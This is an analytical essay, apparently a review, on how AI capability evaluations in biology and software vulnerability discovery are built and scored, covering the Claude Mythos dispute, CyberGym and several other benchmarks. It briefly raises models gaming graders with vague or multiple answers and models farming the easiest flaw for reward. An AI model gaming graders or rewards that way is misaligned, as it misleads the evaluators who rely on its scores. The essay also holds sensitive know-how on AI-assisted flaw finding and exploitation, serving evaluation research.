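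ProtocolQA is the only one of the four tests on which Astra falls short of OpenAI's expert mark. That shortfall isn't enough to show that models struggle without answer options, because Astra beat the expert mark on TroubleshootingBench, which also requires written answers. It scored 48.4%, against an expert mark of 36.4%, on 156 questions that scientists wrote about procedures they had used themselves and that are not available online. The system card also gives no multiple-choice score for ProtocolQA, so it doesn't show how much answer options would change Astra's result.

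FutureHouse's ProtocolQA was part of a larger benchmark, LAB-Bench. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) present its successor, with more than 1,900 tasks. They say the original used multiple choice to make grading easier. Most of the new tasks require written answers. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task.

The missing options account for only part of that drop. The new version of ProtocolQA also has longer and more complicated procedures, and in some questions the model has to find the error in a PDF of the published method. Other tasks require it to find the right paper first.

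One part of the benchmark does separate these effects. Laurent and colleagues ask questions about figures and tables in three ways, all requiring a written answer: with an image of the figure, with the whole paper, and with nothing, so that the model has to find the paper itself. Scores fell when the model received the paper instead of the image, and fell again when it received nothing. A test without answer options is therefore still fairly closed if the evaluator provides the document that contains the answer.

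### What graders of written answers get wrong

Requiring written answers can make a model look less capable than it is, because many questions have several good answers. When Chandak and colleagues removed the questions that were too vague without their options or had more than one correct answer, they lost more than half of their data. In a question about a failed experiment, two different changes might both rescue it, but the answer key may list only one. This could explain some of Astra's low score on ProtocolQA, though OpenAI gives no evidence either way.

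Laurent and colleagues deal with this in two ways. For some tasks, such as designing the short pieces of DNA used to copy a gene, they use a computer simulation, rather than an answer key, to check whether the design would work. For laboratory procedures, they asked experts to introduce an error that would cause an unambiguous failure, so that only one correction should count.

Graders can also be too generous. Models that grade without seeing the correct answer are particularly unreliable. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mistakes made by the strongest such graders were wrong answers marked as correct. When given the correct answer, even a very small model graded the maths problems almost perfectly, with an agreement of 0.97.

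Matching works less well when answers are long. A lenient grader may give full credit to a model that lists six possible causes of a failure, one of which is correct, even though someone in a laboratory would still have to try all six. For this reason, Laurent and colleagues instruct the model to name only one important error. A long answer could also contain the correct fix along with a separate mistake that would ruin the experiment, and a grader looking only for the fix would miss the mistake. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could deliberately exploit their graders with vague or multiple answers, and they warn that guarding against this may require stronger graders.

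### Refusals and the latest scores

Developers train their models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal looks like ignorance if the grader simply marks it wrong. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its calculation instead. The last column of this table applies SecureBio's method to OpenAI's figures:

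| Test | Format | Expert mark | Refusals wrong | Refusals right | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Select every true statement | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| Tacit knowledge | One of four | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| ProtocolQA | Written answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Written answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57.0% |

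How refusals are scored changes the conclusion on only one test, which covers tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up from colleagues or by doing the work. Astra answered 38 of the test's 60 questions correctly and refused 16. To reach the expert mark, it would have needed to answer ten of those 16 correctly. That seems likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless it tended to refuse the hardest questions.

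Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit, but it is a poor way to compare models because a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI says that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. Leaving refusals out avoids that problem but can leave too little to analyse. When SecureBio assessed a pre-release model on a protein-design task, it could correct the result for refusals, but the number of refusals limited further analysis. It is better to test a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI does this for its higher threshold, Critical, but the scores in the table come from the ordinary model.

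OpenAI concludes that Astra should count as High, and says the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may now be too easy to be useful. When SecureBio ran the virology test itself, Astra scored 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had seen. Astra scored 65.9% on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider potential weapons. That is about the same as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer of Beam also uses both tests, and places its model among the best on the virology test.

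For the most capable models, developers are moving away from question-and-answer tests. In a review of Anthropic's biology assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic now focuses on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The newest automated test of this that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task from May 2026.

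For the Critical threshold, which includes helping experts to create new threats, OpenAI has models predict the results of laboratory experiments. In one test, the model is given measurements for about half of a set of variants of a human protein and predicts the rest. Astra's predictions accounted for 40% of the variation in the results, below the provisional threshold of 60%. OpenAI sensibly argues that because this task is more constrained than designing something new, a low score may indicate limited ability at the harder task. By the same reasoning, a model that fails a multiple-choice test without refusing to answer would probably also fail without the options, but a model that passes might still be unable to help someone who has no list of possible answers.

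## Vulnerability tests that hand over the vulnerable code

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it shouldn't, such as crash, leak data or run the attacker's commands. A disclosed vulnerability usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies that specific flaw in that product. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a general class of mistake. CWE-79, for example, covers web pages that display a visitor's input without first making it safe, and many CVEs fall into that class.

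To find a vulnerability, someone has to choose which code to examine and then recognise what is wrong with it. Choosing can be most of the work, because a large project may contain tens of thousands of files, and a single file may contain dozens of functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection, judging code that has already been selected, from localisation, working out which code to select. A test that supplies one vulnerable function measures only detection.

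### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. In the argument that followed, several groups tested other models on the same two flaws but supplied different amounts of code, which created a natural experiment.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described both flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. One was a 17-year-old mistake in the operating system FreeBSD, whose file-sharing code copied data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fit. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The OpenBSD flaw was much subtler because it appeared only when three separate problems in the code combined.

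Mythos started with the whole project. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then worked on one file each, starting with the highest rated, with a general instruction to find a vulnerability. Each copy could run the software to check suspected flaws.

For OpenBSD, a thousand such runs cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues say this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A test that supplies the right file corresponds to the $50 run and leaves out the rest of the search. (The $20,000 also bought several dozen other findings, so it isn't the price of one flaw.)

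AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, soon replied that much cheaper models could do a lot of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, isolated the vulnerable FreeBSD function and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models. Fort also told them that the function handles network data and that the sender controls one of the lengths. All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected the flaw in a single reply, but several also reported it in the patched version.

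The OpenBSD function was harder. Even with a prompt that pointed the models towards one of the three contributing problems, only GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole flaw. Kimi K2 reconstructed part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure. Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a scan without such help.

### Whole file against single function

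Ten days after the Mythos announcement, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a test in which five models received first the whole file containing each flaw, and then only the vulnerable function, with eight runs per model in each condition. The prompt was roughly "find the vulnerability in this file". It omitted the background that AISLE had supplied, but still revealed that there was a vulnerability to find.

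The table counts the runs in which a model reported the right function as its main finding and explained a good part of the flaw, meaning at least two of the three contributing problems for OpenBSD and part of the mechanism for FreeBSD. The counts are based on Semgrep's run-by-run results, which differ in places from its summaries.

| Model (8 runs per column) | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
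|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| All models (of 40) | 1 | 29 | 2 | 25 |

When the models were given a function instead of a whole file, successful runs rose from 3 out of 80 to 54 out of 80. This is the cleanest measurement of how much supplying the location helps, because the models and the flaws stayed the same. However, it covers only two flaws, and even in the whole-file runs, the models were given the right file.

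Part of the improvement is automatic, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name the wrong one. In the whole-file runs, the models mentioned the right function 21 times but made it their main finding only three times. Qwen mentioned it in all eight OpenBSD runs but led with a different flaw in seven of them. In a whole file, the right function has to outrank every other function, much as the true owner of an account has to outrank every other suspect in a pool. Semgrep's scoring also gives no credit for a different flaw, even if it is real.

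Semgrep concluded that no model found the right answer reliably, even when given the function. That seems too harsh for FreeBSD. Gemini flagged the function every time without explaining the mechanism. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 flagged it and partly explained the flaw every time, but missed full marks because Semgrep also required the exact limit on the overflow. AISLE marked more leniently, so the two companies' results on the isolated FreeBSD function agree better than their headlines do.

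The whole-file failures are also weaker evidence than they look. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of ten will miss it in eight straight runs 43% of the time, but an attacker who could pay for a hundred runs would almost certainly succeed. The software around the model also matters. Opus missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs of Semgrep's whole-file test. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, a third company, Vidoc Security, ran Opus 4.6 inside an open-source coding agent and reproduced the flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed all three times.

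Both main parties had a commercial interest in the question. AISLE sells a system that can use many models, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells code-scanning software and concluded that models do better when conventional software first picks out suspicious code for them.

### Can a cheap system do the narrowing?

Fort defends the isolated-code tests by arguing that any good system narrows the search before a model looks closely. Anthropic's set-up also did this, by rating files and giving each copy of the model just one. If narrowing costs little, then recognising a flaw in selected code is a real part of finding vulnerabilities, and small models can do it. They also cost so little to run that they can read all the code, so nobody has to choose where to look.

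*System Over Model*, which Fort published a week after his first article, describes a scanner that does this. For every file in a project, the scanner has a cheap model write a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. It then sends a second request to find flaws, using general prompts tuned to memory errors. Finally, it reviews each reported flaw over several more rounds, trying to reject it.

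Fort first ran the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. Six models had three attempts each and found the flaw in 13 of the 18 attempts. GPT-5.4 found it three times out of three, compared with two out of eight in Semgrep's test of the same file. The samples are small and the two tests were marked differently, but the results suggest that a simple supporting system can recover much of the performance lost with a bare prompt.

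The more persuasive part of the reply is a scan of the roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. It took ten hours with GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic review, and Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 ranked highest. Some were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that had apparently been there for 26 years. Nobody could have steered the scanner towards these bugs, because they were unknown beforehand. All the scans and tests together cost less than $100.

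Critics respond that AISLE narrowed its search for the flaws Mythos found by using knowledge of where they were. Fort picked out the FreeBSD function because Anthropic had already announced the flaw, and he later tested his scanner on the file he knew contained it. Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), by the company's founder, compares this to security vendors rushing to show that their tools could find the Heartbleed bug after it was disclosed. In this view, finding a known flaw again proves little unless the vendor also reports how many false alarms its tool raised.

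Fort answers that the scanner reads each file separately, so scanning the surrounding files too would not change the result. It would not change whether the scanner notices the flaw, but it would produce more reports, and someone would have to find the real flaw among them.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside test by clearbluejar, the scanner found the flaw with two small open models when it examined only the right file, but both models missed it at first in the surrounding group of about 50 files. Of the 30 Gemma 4 31B reports that survived review, only one described a real defect, and it was a different one. The misses were mostly due to chance. In repeated runs on the vulnerable file, Gemma reported the flaw all 17 times, and the other model's review stage kept it 11 times out of 14.

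Repetition did not eliminate the false alarms. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut Gemma's 30 reports to five and kept the FreeBSD flaw in all five separate checks. Fort is therefore right that better systems can compensate for weaker models, but a test on a single file could not have shown that this stage was necessary.

AISLE's case still has a gap on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester's essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Fort's follow-up reports rediscovering only the simpler FreeBSD flaw.

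A test that supplies the location of the vulnerable code therefore leaves out different parts of the task depending on how the attacker works. An attacker who has a cheap model read every file doesn't need to know where to look, but does need a way to sort through hundreds of reports. If the model is slow and expensive, the attacker has to choose which files it should read, and supplying the location removes that choice.

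### A benchmark that supplies the files

Later benchmarks test many more flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 CVEs from eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. AISLE built the benchmark entirely from flaws its own systems had found, so the set leaves out any that those systems missed.

For each flaw, the model receives between one and seven files, always including the main vulnerable one. The files contain a median of 911 lines. The model gets no description of the flaw, but the choice of files narrows down where to look, and the paper calls it a "substantial localization oracle". A stronger model then compares the reports with the answer key and gives credit only when a report identifies the same code, cause, attack condition and consequence.

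Each model made four passes, and a flaw counted as found if any pass found it. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, finding 65 of the 95 flaws (68%). A single pass typically found 12 to 20 fewer, which would put Luna's score at roughly 45 to 53. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because nobody checked whether reports that matched none of the 95 flaws described real ones.

Results varied by programming language, with the median model finding 81% of the flaws in JavaScript and 31% of those in C. Simecek and colleagues suspect that in C the evidence often lies outside the supplied files. If so, restricting the model to a few files makes the task easier by removing the search, but can also make it harder by hiding code needed to recognise the flaw.

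### A benchmark that supplies only the weakness class

VLoc Bench, a benchmark by Priyanshu and colleagues, tests whether a model can find vulnerable code without being given its location. It has 500 real vulnerabilities from 290 repositories. The model receives the whole repository and a general description of one weakness class, but nothing about the particular flaw. It can use up to 15 commands to search and read files before listing the suspected files. The answer key is the set of program files that the developers changed to fix the vulnerability.

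File F1 measures how well the two sets of files match, by combining precision and recall:

File F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the developers' fix changed three files, and the model names two files, only one of which is among them. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3, so File F1 is (2 × 1/2 × 1/3) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.4. The score would be 1 if the model named exactly the three changed files, and 0 if it named none of them. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all 500 tasks.

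The best of the 27 models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.229. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named even one correct file.

The paper reports that GPT-5.5 named exactly the right files in 10% of tasks and at least one right file in 36%, so its average of 0.229 doesn't mean that it solved 23% of the tasks. The 36% may be more relevant to an attacker, who doesn't need to list every file that a complete repair would change. But the developers may have changed some files that weren't vulnerable, so a correct file isn't always a useful clue.

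Scoring against the answer key may also understate a model's ability. If a repository contains a second flaw of the same class, a model that finds only the second flaw scores zero. The model has to search the whole repository, but the test is still partly closed because the description specifies the kind of flaw to look for.

The VLoc Bench team, mostly based at Cisco, also develops models for this task, which gives it an interest in the benchmark. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's three-billion-parameter model scores 0.223, almost level with GPT-5.5. This result supports Fort's view that a small model can do well at a narrow security task.

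### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

It is tempting to read the drop from 68% to 0.229 as the cost of having to search. But the two benchmarks differ in almost every respect:

| | HoF-Bench | VLoc Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 95, all found by AISLE's systems | 500, from public security advisories |
| Code to examine | One to seven files, including the main vulnerable one | Whole repository |
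| Hint about the flaw | None | Weakness class |
| Main languages | C, PHP, JavaScript | Go, Java, JavaScript, Python, Rust |
| Repeated attempts | Success in any of four passes counts | Average of three runs |
| Limit on searching | Location already supplied | 15 commands |
| What earns credit | The same flaw, correctly explained | Overlap with the files changed in the fix |
| Best score | 65 of 95 (68%) | 0.229 File F1 |

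Some of these differences, especially the four passes, raise the HoF-Bench score. Others, such as the requirement for a correct explanation and the large share of flaws in C, lower it. HoF-Bench also left out the strongest models, while VLoc Bench included several of the best available at the time.

The 15-command limit is particularly severe. Across all models, about a third of the imperfect attempts used up nearly all their commands without naming any file. GPT-5.5 did this in about 16% of tasks. In about 48%, it named only wrong files, so running out of commands was not its main problem, though it might have chosen better files after a longer search. Testing GPT-5.5 on all 500 tasks cost $141, about 28 cents per task, whereas Anthropic's OpenBSD search averaged nearly $20 per run. VLoc Bench therefore probably understates what a well-funded attacker could find, while HoF-Bench overstates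 what a small model could find for someone who doesn't know where to look.

Comparisons within VLoc Bench avoid most of these problems because the models, scoring and command limit were the same throughout. The average score across all 27 models fell from 0.598 in repositories smaller than 100 kilobytes to 0.058 in those larger than 10 megabytes. This is reasonable evidence that having more code to search makes the task much harder, although the smallest group had only 20 tasks and large projects may differ from small ones in other ways.

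A more recent test confirms that whole codebases remain difficult, at least without specialised software. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on four codebases with 144 confirmed flaws of one kind, in which a web application lets users reach other people's records. With a standard prompt, newer models found between 6.7% and 38.2% of the flaws, and Claude Opus 5 found the most. Mythos found 13.9%, but it ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep graded it by a different method.

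The share of flaws found by a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied 6.5-fold across three sets of supporting software. Semgrep makes some of that software and so has an interest in the result, but the result fits Fort's argument. A low score on a whole-repository test can therefore reflect a poor search system as much as a weak model.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

None of these tests requires the model to attack anything. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and building one is a separate skill from finding the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic was most worried about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a post on flyingpenguin, a blog critical of Anthropic, reports that Carlini similarly said by email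 that the FreeBSD example was there to show the exploit Mythos had written, and that detecting the flaw was not the main claim. AISLE does not claim to have matched Mythos at building exploits.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reached different conclusions about exploiting flaws and discovering them. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It found no comparable benchmark for discovering flaws in source code on which the best models still had much room to improve (VLoc Bench came out later), so for discovery it had to rely on what happened when organisations used the model.

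That evidence is ambiguous. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, which people and other AI tools had already examined thoroughly. Fort says in the comments on the LessWrong essay that AISLE's system then found six more in curl. Mythos found far more in Firefox, whose developers, according to the essay, credited it with 271 of the 423 security bugs they fixed in April.

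Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage there is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. This is plausible, but it rests partly on AISLE's first set of tests, in which the models received the vulnerable function. Those tests show that earlier models could recognise the flaws, but not that they would have found them in the full codebase.

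The evidence on exploitation is stronger, but it comes from an even narrower kind of task. Several benchmarks in Epoch AI's index give the model a description of a known vulnerability. This resembles the situation of an attacker who works from published flaws, but it doesn't test whether the model can find unreported ones.

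## Naming the flaw in advance raises some scores and hides other finds

A description of the flaw tells the model what to look for and often roughly where, while a supplied file tells it only where to look. An evaluator can measure how much the description helps by giving one model the same tasks with and without it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects.

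### CyberGym's four levels

CyberGym takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and records which ones cause memory errors. The agent must write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. The agent succeeds only if this input crashes the vulnerable program but not a patched version, so the input must trigger the flaw that the developers fixed.

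The benchmark has four levels, and each adds something to the level before:

| Level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable code | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a crash record showing the functions, files and lines involved | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the developers' fix and the patched code | 17.1% |

The description alone nearly tripled GPT-4.1's success rate, and all the additions together raised it almost fivefold, from about 53 flaws to about 258. These results are from 2025 and GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, so they measure the effect of the information, not what AI can currently do.

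This is the cleanest design available because the levels in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) "differ only in the information handed to the agent". The model, supporting software, flaws and grader stay the same. Semgrep's comparison of whole files with single functions was similar but covered only two flaws.

Even so, the step from level 0 to level 1 mixes two effects. At level 0 the agent can look for any flaw, but the grader counts only the listed one. With the description added at level 1, the agent can find that flaw more easily and also knows that it is the one that will earn credit. The later steps don't have this problem, because the agent knows its target from level 1 onwards.

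The Level 1 descriptions have a median length of only 24 words, but they usually give the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. Wang and colleagues removed flaws whose records were too vague to provide these details. In one example, the description names the vulnerable function and the length check it lacks, and the agent begins by searching the code for the function's name.

Level 3 represents an attacker who works from a published patch. Level 0 is closer to someone looking for an unreported flaw, although that person would accept any useful one.

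### Level 1 is nearly used up

When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best systems solved about 20% of level 1 tasks. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026. By August, according to TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, TrendAI's own system led with 97.0%, compared with 84.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

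The 97% is a poor measure of any one model, because TrendAI's system combines seven models from four developers and solved about 30% of the tasks without a language model. The system also went through 60 rounds of development and reuses successful inputs from related tasks. This is a legitimate way to build a security product, but a new project wouldn't come with solved examples from the same test.

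depthfirst points out that some of the remaining failures at level 1 come from faults in the test, or from agents that triggered a different bug. It argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may therefore mean little. It also says that companies still mostly publish level 1 results, so their scores can't show how much a description helps the latest models. A model that scores 84% at level 1 might score 20% or 70% at level 0. And because level 1 is so close to the ceiling, the crash record and the fix can add at most 16 points to that model's score, however useful they are.

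### The effect varies from test to test

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, applied the same idea to attacks on running systems, using models from 2026. Their web tasks contain 110 flaws in 15 applications. At the lowest hint level, the agent receives only the application's address. The next level adds a list of the vulnerable pages, and the highest adds the type of flaw on each page. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. On simulated company networks, where the hints were a network map and then specific weaknesses, it rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. So disclosure still makes a large difference for a model much stronger than GPT-4.1.

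For most agents, knowing which pages were vulnerable helped more than knowing the types of flaw. On the company networks, the map did little for several agents, while being told specific weaknesses helped more clearly. Liu and colleagues conclude that exploring the target and planning several steps ahead are still the main obstacles.

An early experiment of this kind produced a much larger gap. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one of five attempts when given the official CVE description, but only one (7%) without it.

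Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The description must have helped GPT-4 exploit flaws as well as find them, unless those five happened to be unusually hard to exploit, which is possible in a sample of only 15.

The gap was much smaller in *CVE-Bench* (2025), where agents exploited up to 25% of web vulnerabilities with a description and up to 13% without one. Disclosure multiplied the success rate by about 12 in one study and by about two in the other, so evaluators have no standard correction to apply. Scores therefore have to be reported with the disclosure setting, which is easy to leave out. For example, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists a CVE-Bench score of 93 for GPT-5.6 Sol in a table that doesn't give the setting.

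### Hints that an attacker could buy

An attacker can do without some hints more easily than others. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected 40 flaws from 25 systems. Companies had paid outsiders rewards, called bug bounties, for reporting these flaws. The researchers tested agents under four conditions: no information, the weakness class, the class plus the title of the bounty report, and the whole report.

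Claude Code succeeded on 5% of the flaws with no information and 57.5% with the full report. OpenAI's Codex, running the model o3, went from 12.5% to 47.5%. But in an example that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent with the report also received the identity of the record to attack and a program that checks whether the attack has worked.

Telling the eight agents only the weakness class raised the total rewards for the flaws they found from $9,700 with no information to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues observe that there are fewer than 1,000 weakness classes, so an attacker without the hint could pay to run the agent once for each class. This wouldn't work for a report title such as "idor bug to delete any org project", because nobody can list all the possible titles in advance.

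That argument seems right, and it means that a test which discloses only the weakness class is closer to an open-world evaluation than one that discloses a description of the flaw. The problem with the argument is that all the runs on the wrong classes could produce false alarms. BountyBench removes most false alarms by requiring the agent to submit a working attack, but many flaws are harder to demonstrate than to suspect.

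### CyberGym-E2E

In June 2026 the CyberGym group publicised a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), that covers the whole job of finding and repairing a flaw. It uses 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 projects with a median of about 613,000 lines of code.

In the patch-only setting, the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and a record of the resulting crash, and must write a fix. In the end-to-end setting, it receives the code and the tools to build the program. It must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and fix it without breaking the project's own tests. Any flaw counts if it makes the program crash under the evaluation's memory checks. The researchers also check whether the fix stops the crash caused by the listed flaw.

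These are the results for the main models, each paired with its developer's own coding agent. Unless marked otherwise, each run had limits of $10 and 90 minutes:

| Model | Tasks | Patch-only | End-to-end, any flaw | End-to-end, fix also stops the listed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 58.5% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 77.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
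| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 920 | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

The gap between patch-only and end-to-end success was 63 points for Opus 4.5 but only 21 for GPT-5.4. Several things besides disclosure affect this gap, so the difference may not mean that newer models hardly need the flaw pointed out.

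Part of Opus 4.5's gap comes from the spending limit, because the model is expensive to run and more than half of its runs hit the $10 limit. Without the limit, its end-to-end score was 34.1%, which reduces its gap to about 48 points. Removing the limit also cut Opus 4.6's gap from 46 points to 23. The two models at the ends of the comparison also come from different developers and faced different sets of tasks.

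More importantly, the two settings are different tasks. The patch-only agent never has to write an input that triggers the flaw, because it receives one. If GPT-5.4 found a flaw by reading the code but couldn't make the program crash, it would fail the end-to-end task for a reason that has little to do with finding flaws. So the gap isn't purely the effect of disclosure, whereas the differences between CyberGym's levels 1, 2 and 3 are.

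A patch-only agent must fix the listed flaw, while an end-to-end agent can fix any flaw. If both must fix the listed flaw, the gap between the two settings barely narrows, from about 75 points for Opus 4.5 to about 65 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is far better than Opus 4.5 at finding some flaw in a large project, but a particular flaw that nobody has pointed out is still hard to find.

### A description that shouldn't be there

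The end-to-end setting is supposed to withhold any description of the vulnerability, but one passage in the paper appears to contradict this. Shi and colleagues looked at 200 of Opus 4.5's runs and write that a typical successful run starts by "parsing the vulnerability description" for function names, file paths and types of flaw. They also blame some failures on descriptions that were too vague.

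The instructions printed in the paper's appendix don't specify which flaw to find. They name the project, tell the agent to find "the vulnerability", and suggest common kinds of memory error to look for. Berkeley RDI's newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), also says that the task never specifies the flaw.

Opus 4.5 also scored higher when it had a description of the flaw. According to *CyberGym*, an online digest of Anthropic's results, it solved 51% of tasks at CyberGym's level 1, which provides a description. In the end-to-end setting, which doesn't, its fixes stopped the listed flaw in only 7.6% of tasks. The cost limit and the extra work of writing a fix would explain some of that difference, but an agent with a description of the listed flaw would surely have found it more often.

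The passage most likely describes runs from an earlier version of the test or borrows from the older paper. The example run in Shi and colleagues' paper involves the same function in the same image library as the example in the CyberGym paper, where the description named that function. The headline figures are probably sound, but the account of how agents search without a description shouldn't be relied on until the researchers clear this up.

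The end-to-end setting isn't fully open. The agent learns from the instructions that the project contains a flaw and which test program it can use to reach the listed flaw with an input.

### Many flaws, one answer

GPT-5.4 found and fixed some flaw in 65.9% of the end-to-end tasks, but its fix stopped the listed flaw in only 22.2% of the tasks. A grader that accepted only fixes for the listed flaw would have missed about two thirds of the successes.

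The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a program contains n flaws, and the agent has a chance p of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a program has twenty flaws and a model has an independent 5% chance of finding each, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Grading against an answer key that lists only one of those flaws would give a success rate of 5%. Extra flaws make it easier to find a way into a program, whereas a larger pool of people makes it harder to identify the owner of an anonymous account.

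Real searches aren't independent, which usually makes the true figure lower. An agent that misunderstands how to build the program will find none of its flaws, however many there are. Repeated attempts on the same flaws show a similar effect. In the web tasks of Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the flaws in an average attempt. If every flaw had been equally likely to be found in each attempt, GPT-5.5 would have found 41% of them across three attempts. It found 28.2%, because some flaws were easy to find every time and others were nearly always too hard to find.

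Giving credit for any flaw can also make a model look too capable. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), David Brumley argued that if every crash earns the same reward, a model can keep finding the easiest flaw and never learn to investigate the others. CyberGym-E2E is exposed to this problem because 92 of its 920 tasks come from the document software Ghostscript and another 73 from a single set of programming tools. An agent might find the same easy flaw in many versions of Ghostscript and receive credit each time. The 65.9% is a share of tasks, so the number of distinct flaws found could be much smaller than the number of tasks credited.

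Models may also remember some of these flaws from their training data. Shi and colleagues checked this by comparing success on flaws disclosed before and after a model's training data ended. Without a cost limit, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 34.2% of the earlier tasks and 34.8% of the later ones, so memory probably explains little of its score. GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. They didn't check GPT-5.4.

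The choice of grader also changes comparisons between models. GPT-5.4 is 22 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro when any flaw counts, but less than two points ahead when only the listed flaw counts. An evaluator who saw only the last column of the table would conclude that the two models were about equally dangerous.

### Captured flags that didn't count

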